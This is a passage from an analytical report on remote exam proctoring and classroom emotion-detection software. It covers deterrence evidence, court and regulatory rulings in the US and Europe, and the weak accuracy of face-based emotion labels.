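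Comparing webcam proctoring with in-person supervision better isolates the effect of the webcam, because both kinds of supervision discourage cheating. In an earlier study, Woldeab and Brothen compared 44 students who took a final exam through ProctorU with 587 who took it at a test centre. The link between general test anxiety and lower scores was stronger in the ProctorU group, mostly among students with high anxiety. This result is only suggestive, because the students chose where to take the exam and the ProctorU group was small.

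Bergmans and colleagues describe two further comparisons. Weiner and Hurtz studied more than 14,000 test-takers and found that scores under online and on-site proctoring overlapped heavily. At the University of Minnesota, psychology students who chose online proctoring scored 8% lower in two semesters than those who chose on-site supervision, and about the same in the third.

On average, a webcam probably does students little more harm than a proctor in the room, at least once they are used to it. It may harm very anxious students more, which would fit the interviews with disabled students. None of these studies followed schoolchildren.

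### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could measure the effect of stress by adding webcam proctoring in a place where students can hardly cheat anyway. They would randomly assign students on one course to take the same exam at home or in a supervised room, and switch the proctoring software on for half of each group. In the supervised room, any drop in scores would come almost entirely from stress, distraction or technical trouble. At home, it would also include the effect of prevented cheating. So:

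effect of prevented cheating = drop at home − drop in the supervised room

If the software lowered scores by 15 points at home and 3 in the exam room, prevented cheating would account for about 12 points. This assumes that the software is equally stressful in both places. It may well be more stressful at home, where the camera shows a student's bedroom and a relative might walk in. In that case, the estimate for cheating would be too high.

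If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment would need about 400 students in each of the two supervised groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. The exam would also have to count towards the grade, because otherwise students would have little reason to cheat or worry.

An easier approach is to compare how students do on questions they can look up and questions they can't, in the same exam taken at home. But AI can now answer many questions that no website covers, so it has become harder to write questions that students can't look up.

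### Deterrence and how long it lasts

Newton and Essex found two studies relevant to whether proctoring discourages cheating. In one, 39.8% of 83 unproctored students admitted to searching the web during an exam, compared with 8.5% of 82 proctored students, though the proctored students may have been more reluctant to confess. In the other, 58.4% of students admitted to cheating overall, but only 16.5% of those whose instructors used anti-cheating software said they had tried to get around it. This second comparison is weak because the two questions were different.

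Deterrence also makes flags less reliable, because it leaves fewer cheaters to find. The software in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. About 77% of its flags would be correct if 39.8% of students cheated, but only about 32% would be if deterrence cut that share to 8.5%.

Bergmans and colleagues compare online proctoring to a placebo, which helps "because people believe that it works". Most of their 30 volunteers thought Proctorio would prevent cheating, although it had flagged none of the six cheaters. The comparison fits less well for cheating that would be easy to spot on a recording, such as two students sitting together and talking. Proctoring is a real deterrent against that, and none of the volunteers tried it.

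Proctoring's effect on subtler cheating depends much more on what students believe. One of the six cheaters used paper notes, looked up answers on his phone and sent a photo to a friend, none of which required training in computer science. Neither Proctorio nor the reviewer caught him.

Nobody seems to have measured how long deterrence lasts once students find out what the software misses. In the online course studied by Vazquez and colleagues, the score gap between unproctored and proctored students shrank from 5% on the first exam to 0.8% on the second. Students may have learned that they could cheat under ProctorU, they may have become less nervous, or the second exam may have been harder to cheat on.

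Deterrence probably fades when students see their friends cheat without consequences, and faster where nobody watches the flagged recordings. A locked-down browser should stay effective longer because it makes cheating on the computer harder, though it doesn't stop students from using a phone under the desk.

### Exam bodies return to test centres

Two large exam bodies have decided that remote supervision is no longer secure enough. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global professional body based in Britain, has held its scheduled exams in test centres since March 2026, except in countries where it has no centre. On November 4, 2025, it stopped selling new remote sittings in most countries for exams that students can book at any time. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites concern about security "as technology evolves".

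ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating systems were "outpacing" safeguards and pointed to AI tools, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. ACCA's return to in-person exams affects a minority of students, because the "vast majority" already used test centres, according to ACCA's Alan Hatfield in PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*. Unlike the LSAT, ACCA does not list disability as grounds for taking an exam at home, but it says it will provide accommodations in its centres.

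LSAC, which runs the LSAT, said it was returning to test centres mainly because of organized cheating. It had already suspended online testing in mainland China after the October 2025 exam. In *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, Krinsky blamed increasingly aggressive businesses there that sell help with cheating. LSAC called test centres "another important deterrent" in a statement quoted by ABA Journal. Its announcement of the return to test centres was not specifically about generative AI, as GradPilot's *Remote LSAT Is Ending* points out.

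GradPilot, an admissions website, also quotes LSAC as saying that remote test-takers were about 40% of the total but accounted for the majority of score holds, which delay a result while LSAC reviews it. Remote test-takers were therefore at least 1.5 times as likely as in-person ones to have a score held. A hold isn't proof of cheating, and remote exams may just look suspicious more often. The remote LSAT also had live proctors, so LSAC's decision wasn't a judgment of automated proctoring alone.

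Caveon's undercover tests suggest that proctors in test centres miss most cheating too. But a centre can supply the computer and keep phones out of the room, which makes AI help harder to get even when nobody is watching closely.

Universities are cutting back on unsupervised exams as well. At Princeton, scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to Topaz and Bahl. ACCA still relies on remote supervision in countries without an exam centre, and argues that fewer remote exams will help keep its security checks effective.

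## Legal challenges to exam proctoring

A student who wants to stop a university from using proctoring software has to base the complaint on an existing law. Constitutional privacy law covers what the camera captures, discrimination law covers whether the software puts some groups of students at a disadvantage, and data protection law covers what the university collects and whether it needs it. Disability claims, like those behind the ETS settlement, mostly concern accommodations. Students have won some of these cases, but usually on narrow grounds.

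### A bedroom scan in Ohio

In January 2021 Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University, objected to a line in a course syllabus that let proctors ask students to show their surroundings. The professor removed the line three days later. On February 17, about two hours before an exam, the university's testing office emailed him that a proctor would check his ID, surroundings and materials. He replied that he had confidential tax documents in his work area and no time to secure them.

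Ogletree took the exam in his bedroom, which he said was the only suitable room in the home he shared with his mother and two siblings. He complied when the proctor asked for a room scan, which took less than a minute and perhaps as little as ten seconds. The proctor later testified that she saw no tax documents. But other students taking the test could see the scan, and the university's vendor kept a recording.

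Ogletree sued Cleveland State University for scanning his room during a remote test, under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable government searches. Judge J. Philip Calabrese ruled in his favour on August 22, 2022. Ogletree's lawyer thought the ruling was the first of its kind in the country, according to ABA Journal's *University that scanned student's room during remote test violated Fourth Amendment*. *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2022), the amended opinion Calabrese issued that December, also settled the remedy.

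Judge Calabrese first had to decide whether a room scan is a search. Under American law, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. Cleveland State argued that room scans were standard practice and that students rarely minded. Calabrese answered that a practice can violate one student's privacy even if nearly all the others accept it. He added that although cameras are common, members of the public can't use them to look inside someone's house without the owner's consent.

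The university's other main argument relied on *Wyman v. James*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court held that a caseworker's visit to a welfare recipient's home was not a search. The recipient could refuse the visit and lose only the benefit. Cleveland State argued that its scan was milder, since no official entered the home and a student who refused could still take the test. Calabrese read *Wyman* as a ruling about welfare, where the same condition applied to every recipient. At Cleveland State, proctors and professors decided case by case whether to scan, and it was unclear what would happen to a student who refused.

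A search can still be lawful if it is reasonable. Because the university was protecting its exams and not investigating a crime, Calabrese used a four-factor test for "special needs" searches, which don't require a warrant.

| Factor | What the judge weighed | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy interest | The home has the strongest protection, and Ogletree was an adult | Ogletree |
| Character of the intrusion | The scan was short and he chose where to point the camera, but he had late notice and few alternatives, and other students could watch | Ogletree |
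| The university's interest | Both sides agreed that fair exams are a legitimate aim | Cleveland State |
| Efficacy | The university offered little evidence that room scans work, beyond a possible deterrent effect | Ogletree |

On the last factor, Ogletree pointed out that a student could leave the camera's view and look at notes in another room. He also said the university could use lockdown browsers and AI monitoring instead. Cleveland State replied that those tools were not effective at detecting and deterring this kind of cheating, and that they sometimes didn't suit students with disabilities. At the time, the university was offering its teachers two such tools, Respondus and Honorlock.

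A schoolchild would find it harder to win on the first factor. Cleveland State cited cases that allowed schools to drug-test pupils without suspecting them of anything. Calabrese distinguished those cases because they concerned minors who must attend school and are temporarily in its custody, which reduces their privacy rights. A pupil's lawyer could reply that this custody doesn't extend to a bedroom at home, but Calabrese didn't have to decide that.

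Calabrese barred Cleveland State from scanning Ogletree's room unless it offered him a reasonable alternative or got his express consent. He refused Ogletree's request for an order covering every student because courts normally grant relief only to the people who sue, and because Ogletree was the only student known to have objected. Nothing in the case showed that the others hadn't consented. Ogletree couldn't get damages because the Eleventh Amendment shields state institutions from them in federal court.

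The university could therefore keep scanning other students' rooms, although any of those students could sue and cite the ruling. The university told the court that it had since changed its policy, but Calabrese declined to judge the changes without evidence of how they worked.

The Cleveland State ruling does not apply to private universities, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* points out that the scan counted as a search partly because Cleveland State is a public institution. A student at a private university would need a different claim, perhaps under a state privacy law or the university's own promises.

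Both sides appealed. PacerMonitor, a service that tracks court dockets, lists the Sixth Circuit appeal as closed on December 4, 2023, but doesn't give the outcome. There seems to be no appellate opinion on whether a room scan is a search. The trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, which could decide the same facts differently.

### A discrimination complaint in Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie was studying for a master's in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam when the university moved its exams online in 2020–21. Proctorio's webcam check repeatedly gave her messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". The software also shut her out of an exam several times, and she had to log in again. She said it recognized her only when she had extra light on her face, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023). She suspected it had trouble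 with her dark skin.

VU denied this, and she took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on discrimination complaints. Its rulings aren't binding, and it can't fine anyone or award damages, as Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* notes.

Dutch law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule or practice particularly disadvantages a protected group, such as people of one race, sex or religion. If a complainant presents enough facts to establish a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side.

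Pocornie met that standard in December 2022. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), she needed only both sides' agreement that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her and research showing that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. The Institute let her rely on general research because she had no effective way to examine the software. It drew on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that allow this when the other side controls the information.

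VU had already offered two pieces of evidence. One was an outside study commissioned by Proctorio, which supposedly found no sign of discrimination. The study was confidential, as the Dutch education minister had told parliament that September in Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022), so the Institute couldn't check it. The other was log data, which VU said showed that Pocornie had no more trouble than other students. The Institute found these data incomplete because they didn't allow a proper comparison between her and the others. For example, VU had not supplied the other students' average login times. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to provide better evidence.

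For future complainants, this is probably the most useful part of the case. A university can't defend itself by repeating a vendor's assurances if nobody else may check them. The 2020 paper *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* explains that under EU law, refusing to provide relevant information can even be enough by itself to shift the burden of proof.

On October 17, 2023, the Institute ruled that VU, on its second attempt, had shown that Pocornie did not have more problems than other students and that her skin colour did not cause the problems she did have. One slow verification and a restart had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). The Institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

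The Institute also accepted that VU, under pressure from the pandemic, had relied on Proctorio's information and not tested the software for bias beforehand. But it found that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint. Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* reports that VU took seven months to deal with the complaint, and that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination.

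In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologized and promised to review its complaint procedures and reconsider remote testing. The Institute's rulings are not binding, but more than three quarters of its findings of discrimination lead to measures, according to *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens* (Rijkaart, 2025), the Dutch government's response to three evaluations of the Institute.

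### Proving a statistical wrong with one student

Naomi Appelman, a lawyer whose organization supported Pocornie, said the ruling "shows how difficult it is to legally prove that an algorithm discriminates". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2025 paper, makes a similar point about European law generally. Indirect discrimination can remain hidden, so people may struggle to show even a first suspicion of it. Pocornie did show a first suspicion but lost at the next stage of the case.

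Part of the difficulty is that one student's login record may not reveal a difference in failure rates between groups. Suppose that face detection fails in 10% of logins by students with lighter skin and 20% of logins by students with darker skin, and that each student logs in eight times. If the failures are independent, about half of the darker-skinned students and about 81% of the lighter-skinned students will have at most one failure. Many darker-skinned students would therefore have an unremarkable record, even though the software fails twice as often for their group. If one of them complained, the university could truthfully show that she had no more trouble than her classmates.

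Comparing groups would reveal disparities that don't show up when comparing individuals. As in the disability example, about 200 students in each group would usually be enough to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%. But students have no access to each other's logs, and universities usually don't record skin tone.

Login data can also miss the disadvantage that Pocornie described. She said after the ruling that she had to sit her exams with a light in her face while her white fellow students did not. If a student gets in on the first try because of such a light, the log shows a normal login. Proctorio agreed in *Response to RTL Nieuws* that face detection depends on lighting, but as with the Louisville results, that doesn't rule out unequal treatment.

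The ruling is still defensible, because VU's data were about Pocornie's own exams, while the research supporting her claim was about face detection in general. If general research were enough to win, a university would lose even when the product it used worked equally well for everyone. But the ruling is weak evidence that Proctorio is unbiased, and the company's customers shouldn't rely on it for that.

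### European data protection rulings

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires universities to justify the data they collect and lets students complain to a regulator without proving harm. It covers private universities as well as public ones, and the best-known penalty was against a private university.

Bocconi University in Milan used Respondus during the pandemic, and a student complained to the Italian data protection authority. On September 16, 2021, the authority fined Bocconi €200,000, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker (2021). EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021) reports that Bocconi had, among other violations, failed to inform students properly and processed their biometric data without a legal basis.

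Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues (2023), in *From data subjects to data suspects*, explain the Italian data protection authority's reasoning and compare it with other European decisions. The authority found that the software turned video of each student into a biometric template, a digital representation of their physical features, and used it to check that they were present and to spot unusual behaviour. The GDPR restricts the processing of such data, and no Italian law authorized it for protecting exams. The authority also treated flagging unusual behaviour as profiling, which carries risks for students that a specific law should have addressed.

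Other violations related more to how Bocconi ran the system. The software generated more information about students' behaviour than was strictly necessary for the exam. Bocconi had planned to keep the data for five years, but cut this to one year during the proceedings. It had informed student representatives about some matters, but the law requires it to inform every student. It also hadn't shown that the data were adequately protected after transfer to the United States.

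Regulators generally reject consent as a basis for exam proctoring, because a student who needs to pass the exam isn't free to refuse. Bocconi therefore could not have solved the problem by asking students to tick a consent box. The regulators' position is stricter than the Ohio ruling, under which a scan would be lawful if Ogletree expressly consented.

Decisions elsewhere in Europe differed, and the main ones that Giannopoulou and colleagues compare are these:

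| Where | Type of proctoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, a high school (2018 case) | Automated | Unlawful: the school hadn't shown that it was necessary or informed students properly |
| Denmark, a university | Recorded for later checks by people | Lawful, with advice on informing students better |
| Iceland, a university | Recorded | Justified in principle, but students received too little information |
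| Italy, Bocconi | Automated, with flags | Unlawful, €200,000 fine |
| Portugal, a university | Automated, with a score | Unlawful: too much data and an opaque score |
| Netherlands, University of Amsterdam | Automated, with flags | Lawful, confirmed on appeal |
| Germany, a distance-learning university | Recorded | Students lost for procedural reasons |

Regulators mostly accepted that universities may record exams when students can't come to campus, but objected when software profiled students or scored their behaviour. The Danish university fared well because it limited its proctoring. It proctored only one exam, in which every correct answer was identical and students didn't have to explain their work. It also chose the least intrusive program and kept recordings for 21 days. Of these decisions, only the Danish high school case concerned exam proctoring in a school.

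The Amsterdam courts were the exception on automated proctoring, ruling against the University of Amsterdam's student council in its suit over Proctorio. The appeal court expected the students to show that a workable, sufficiently fraud-resistant alternative existed for every type of exam, and they couldn't. Giannopoulou and colleagues attribute the result largely to this lack of evidence. In Pocornie's case, by contrast, the burden of proof shifted to VU.

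Courts and regulators also disagreed about whether the software processed biometric data. The first Amsterdam judge quickly concluded that using flags to analyse behaviour did not involve biometric data. The Italian authority concluded that it did, even though Respondus wasn't using the data to identify anyone. The GDPR defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, so the Amsterdam reading seems closer to the text. Italian law regulates biometric data more broadly, which helps explain the difference.

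The Italian and Portuguese authorities also disagreed about human review. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The Italian authority held that the rule didn't apply to Bocconi, because the software didn't make the final decision. The Portuguese authority examined a similar system and doubted that the review was genuine. Teachers had no instructions on how to use the score and didn't know what produced it, so they had little basis for their own conclusion. This doubt looks well founded, given how often proctors at Duolingo upheld fake alerts and how few flagged sessions anyone opened in ProctorU's figures.

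An Amsterdam ruling could make such review harder. The appeal court held that the university didn't have to fully explain how Proctorio detects suspicious behaviour, because doing so could help students cheat. That is a real concern, but a student who doesn't know what triggered a flag can't easily contest it.

In December 2022, an emergency judge at the administrative court in Montreuil, near Paris, suspended the University of Paris 8's use of TestWe, a French proctoring program, for its distance-learning exams. The judge found serious doubt about whether the monitoring was lawful, given how much personal data it involved. The order was provisional and left the full legal question open. The French data protection authority's 2020 guidance made a distinction similar to the one in the table. The authority did not consider live video surveillance of an exam disproportionate at first sight,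 but warned that facial recognition and remote control of a student's computer might be.

### Biometric lawsuits in Illinois

In Europe, the university is responsible for the proctoring it chooses, and the vendor is usually treated as working on its behalf. In Illinois, universities have mostly avoided liability, leaving vendors to defend the lawsuits.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data such as a scan of facial geometry. It lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving any further harm. During the pandemic, students filed class actions alleging that proctoring software had collected their face data.

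State universities are exempt because the law covers only private entities. Private universities have relied on an exemption for financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Federal regulators treat universities as financial institutions because they make and administer student loans. Federal judges accepted the argument in *Doe v. Northwestern University* and *Duerr v. Bradley University*, both in early 2022, and dismissed the claims without deciding whether the universities had collected biometric data lawfully.

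Vendors can't normally use that exemption. In an undated post, *No Social Media Magic*, Proctorio says that the BIPA case against it was dismissed and that other proctoring companies remained defendants. Proctorio presents the dismissal as a vindication, but a case can be dismissed for many reasons unrelated to how the software handles faces.

BIPA requires vendors to get written consent for face checks whether or not the checks are accurate, so a student's win in a BIPA case doesn't show that the software works badly.

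### Proctorio's suit against a critic

On September 2, 2020, Proctorio sued Ian Linkletter, who worked with educational technology at the University of British Columbia (UBC), for copyright infringement. UBC used Proctorio's software, and Linkletter had criticized it on Twitter that year, linking to the company's help videos on YouTube to support his concerns.

Linkletter gives his account in slides for BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025). UBC banned Proctorio in March 2021, with narrow exceptions, but the lawsuit continued. He tried to have it thrown out under a British Columbia law that protects speech on matters of public interest, but the province's Court of Appeal ruled against him in 2023. The case was still going in October 2025, more than five years after it began.

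Proctorio argues that the videos were meant for instructors and that it may control who sees its material. A company can have a legitimate interest in that, since a detailed guide to its settings could help students avoid being flagged. The courts that refused to end the case early decided only that the claim could proceed, not that Linkletter had broken the law.

The suit could discourage research by outsiders, who have produced much of the evidence on proctoring. Satheesan examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension, Burgess and colleagues reverse-engineered four exam programs, and Bergmans and colleagues published Proctorio's settings along with their test results. Vendors rarely publish comparable tests. If a staff member who shares links to help videos risks five years in court, others may decide against doing a critical study, though nobody seems to have measured how many people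 the case has discouraged.

### Accuracy remains untested

None of these decisions established how often proctoring flags are correct. Calabrese considered whether room scans prevent cheating, but he had little evidence and wasn't judging automatic flags. The Institute for Human Rights asked whether Pocornie had more trouble than her classmates, and never had to calculate an error rate for students with dark skin. The judges in the Illinois cases against universities didn't reach the stage of examining the software.

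European regulators could have applied Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. In the decisions that Giannopoulou and colleagues compare, regulators found violations of the rules on fairness and transparency, purpose limitation, data minimization and storage limitation, but not of the accuracy rule. That rule would be hard to apply, because the record of a student's behaviour may be accurate even when the suspicion is wrong, and a university could say that a suspicion score is only a reason to look at the recording. A student would have to argue that the score amounts to a claim about cheating, and that the claim is usually false.

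The rulings are also dated, since most concern software and exam rules from the pandemic, when judges and regulators gave universities more leeway because students couldn't come to campus. A university that requires home proctoring today can't rely on that argument. There seem to be few newer rulings, so it's unclear how much stricter a court would be now. The EU's AI Act classifies software that monitors students during tests as high-risk, and may eventually require vendors to state how accurate their products are.

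A lawsuit by a student who failed a course or lost a professional licence because of a disputed flag would be a better test of accuracy. The university would have to defend that accusation, and the student's lawyer could ask how many earlier flags had held up. California's bar examiners could have answered that question in 2021 because they had counted their notices and how many they upheld, but most universities probably couldn't. The Dutch interim ruling suggests that in a discrimination case, a university whose only answer is a confidential audit by the vendor may have to produce better evidence or lose.

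## Inferring emotion and attention from students' faces

A university can sometimes establish whether a flagged student cheated, but it is much harder to check whether a student whom software labelled "confused" really was, because nobody else can see the feeling and the student may not describe it accurately. Developers usually deal with this by training the software to match the judgments of observers who watched videos of students.

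An emotion or attention label inferred from a student's face can help a teacher only if the software reads the face correctly, the expression reveals what the student feels, and that feeling is related to how well the student is learning.

### From the camera to the teacher's screen

In *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement*, Ainebyona, Oguti and colleagues (2026) describe a cheap prototype system for lecture rooms, built at Soroti University in Uganda. They tried it only on a small scale, but they explain each step.

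1. A camera at the front of the room takes a picture every two seconds.
2. The software finds each face, using an older detection method from the OpenCV library, and compares it with the stored faces of enrolled students to record who is present.
3. It shrinks the face to 64 by 64 pixels and feeds it to a neural network, which gives a probability to each of four labels: engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration.
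4. The system picks the label with the highest probability and stores it with the student's identity and the time.
5. A web page shows the lecturer the mix of emotions in the room, how it changes during the lecture, and each student's own emotional history.

Other systems measure individual facial movements before assigning a label. They often use the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each movement a number, such as 4 for lowered brows and 12 for raised corners of the mouth.

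The fourth step in the Soroti system always assigns one of the four labels, even if the student feels none of the four things. If the network gives engagement a probability of 28% and the other three labels slightly less, the system records the student as engaged. The database keeps the probability, but a chart that counts labels wouldn't show how close the decision was. The network also classifies each picture separately, so it can't distinguish a student who is frowning for a moment from one who has been frowning for ten minutes.

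### Labels from people watching videos

The Soroti network learned its labels from DAiSEE, a widely used collection of 9,068 ten-second clips of 112 people filmed during online learning (Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues, *DAiSEE*, 2016). Crowd workers, with no input from the students in the clips, rated how bored, confused, engaged and frustrated each person looked, on four levels from very low to very high. Ten people rated each clip, according to *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025). Psychologists rated some clips as a check, and a statistical method gave more weight to the more reliable raters, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (2025).

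Ainebyona and colleagues gave each clip a single label, the emotion with the highest rating. Four of the five example clips in their paper have equal ratings for boredom and engagement. They labelled all four "boredom", apparently because it comes first in the table. The network was therefore trained to classify some students as bored even though raters had found them just as engaged.

The paper reports an accuracy of 89.5%, but accuracy on new students would probably be much lower. The researchers took ten pictures from each ten-second clip and seem to have split the pictures at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. If so, for each test picture, an average of about seven of the other nine from the same clip would be in the training set. The network could then do well by recognizing the person, the shirt or the room. Also, the four groups of clips add up to 154, but the paper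 gives a total of 138.

The test contained about equal numbers of examples of each emotion, although frustration is rare in DAiSEE. The researchers found only 34 clips with the highest frustration rating. In their test, 89% of "frustrated" labels were right. If only 4 students in 1,000 were frustrated at a given moment, about 11% of those labels would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

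Several researchers have found problems with DAiSEE's ratings. *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement* (2022), a review of the datasets in this field, describes critics who compared clips of the same student rated at different engagement levels and doubted the ratings. One group of critics proposed replacing the four levels with a continuous scale. *CMOSE* (2023) notes that many models distinguish poorly between disengaged, engaged and highly engaged students, and presents a new dataset whose labellers were trained by psychologists. This training should make the labels more consistent, but the labellers still have to guess students' engagement from video.

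In *ConfusionBench*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined DAiSEE's clips for confusion. They write that some clips labelled confused show little or no sign of it, while others labelled not confused do show signs. A confused look may also last only one or two seconds of a ten-second clip.

To build a better test, they cut the clips into two-second pieces and used two AI models, Qwen and Gemini, to find likely cases of confusion. Two researchers reviewed the results and kept the 301 pieces on which they agreed. Two experts in facial expression and cognition then confirmed confusion in 224 of these, rejected 31 and were unsure about 46. The experts therefore didn't confirm confusion in about a quarter of the pieces where both models and both researchers had pointed to it.

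A system can agree with such labels without being accurate. If observers called every student with a blank face bored, a network that learned this rule perfectly would score 100%, even if most of those students were listening closely. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a major review of the science of facial expressions, that emotion researchers themselves often call agreement "accuracy".

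An alternative is to ask students how they feel, but self-reports have problems too. People aren't always aware of their feelings or able to describe them. Wang, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions*, add that students may hide negative feelings on questionnaires for fear of criticism from teachers and parents. They see this as a reason to observe students instead, but a student with that fear can also feign interest for a camera.

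### Reading the expression

Early commercial products sometimes made basic errors. Gupta and colleagues found that the program Affdex could rate people as attentive when their eyes were closed or they were looking away from the screen. Newer software is much better, though the improvement varies with what it has to recognize.

Wang and colleagues tested two vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that take pictures and text. They gave the models 5,000 images of students watching instructional videos, 1,000 for each of five expressions, and asked them to choose the right expression for each image. Llama-3.2-11B was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 55%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

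Both models did well on happy faces, which usually have a visible smile. But they recognized only 1 to 2% of the distracted students, even though the instructions defined distraction by visible signs such as looking away from the screen. Qwen recognized confusion fairly well, while Llama did poorly. These were small models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

Dong and colleagues tested newer models on their own benchmark, which combines the 224 confirmed cases of confusion with 226 clips without it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview classified 80% of the clips correctly, and Qwen3-VL-4B 69%. Gemini detected 89% of the confused students but also flagged about 29% of the others. If 10% of students looked confused at a given moment, only about a quarter of Gemini's flags would be correct.

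Even these scores are probably too high. All the confirmed clips had first passed through a Gemini filter, so the benchmark leaves out any confused students the filter missed. Most of the other clips were easy to classify because they showed none of the usual signs of confusion.

In ten longer videos of about five minutes each, Gemini reported 201 episodes of confusion, compared with 101 in the reference labels. Some of the extra episodes are fragments of a longer one. In one video, the student was labeled as confused throughout, and Gemini reported 22 separate episodes. But only 38% of Gemini's episodes matched a labeled one, even under a loose rule for how much they had to overlap.

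*Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (Chowdhury and Chowdhury, 2026) reports the highest recent score. Its system rates the engagement of groups of seven to nine students as low, medium or high, based on their movements and the whole scene. Its ratings matched the human coders' on 96.2% of the clips. The coders had rated visible behaviour, such as whether students took part and stayed on task. Chowdhury and Chowdhury say the system doesn't measure emotions or how deeply students are thinking.

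There are also reasons to doubt that it would reach 96% in another classroom. All the clips came from 21 sessions, and the authors don't say whether they kept the test sessions out of the training data. Differences in frame rate could also have helped the system tell the clips apart. Clips of low engagement originally had 2 to 30 frames per second, and clips of high engagement had 22 to 30. The authors converted every clip to 30 frames per second by repeating or blending frames, but a system that analyses movement might still detect the difference.

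The next table compares each score with what software would get by always giving the most common label.

| Test | What counts as right | Always the same label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainebyona and colleagues, four emotions | Label derived from crowd ratings | 30% | 89.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, five expressions | The dataset's label | 20% | 51% and 55% |
| Dong and colleagues, short clips | Mostly the experts' or researchers' judgement | 50% | 69% and 80% |
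| Dong and colleagues, long videos | Labels based on the experts' clips | about 53% | 57% and 69% |
| Chowdhury and Chowdhury, group engagement | Coders' rating of behaviour | 48% | 96.2% |

The software scored highest in the two tests where it had probably seen pictures of the same people during training. None of the five tests compared the software's answer with what the students said they felt.

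### From the expression to the feeling

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For software to infer anger from a scowl, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry (sensitivity) and seldom when they are not (specificity).

People usually don't show the expected facial expression when they feel an emotion. In an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, they showed it in 19% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 15 to 25% depending on the emotion. Most studies didn't report how often people make the expression without the emotion, so little is known about how specific each expression is to its emotion. But Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science (*Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*) that people scowl when they are concentrating as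 well as when they are angry.

Dong and colleagues treat lowered brows combined with tightened eyelids as the most reliable sign of confusion. But a student who frowns at a hard problem may be lost or may be about to solve it, so software that looks for confusion could misread the expression.

The popular belief that emotions have clear facial expressions comes partly from posed faces. Barrett and colleagues found that people asked to act out an emotion match the stereotyped expression much more closely than people who feel it. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, criticize their field for relying on posed faces. Even actors vary a lot when they are given a detailed situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* covers 13 kinds of emotion, and the actors portrayed only fear, happiness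 and surprise with moderate consistency.

The figure of 19% comes from work by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who later published a revised analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). The average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions don't reliably come with their expected expressions.

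*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replies that these effects are large by the standards of psychology, about 1.5 times the average in social psychology. It also argues that they would have been larger if the analysis had included studies such as those that compare the same person at different times.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, which is far too little for judging a particular student.

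The best evidence for regularity comes from much larger studies that cover more than six emotions. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, showed 2,185 short emotional videos to people in North America, Europe, Japan and elsewhere. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of the viewers' reactions, along with reports of what the viewers felt. When the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who had watched a video, they could predict the average feeling well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single person's face, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.14.

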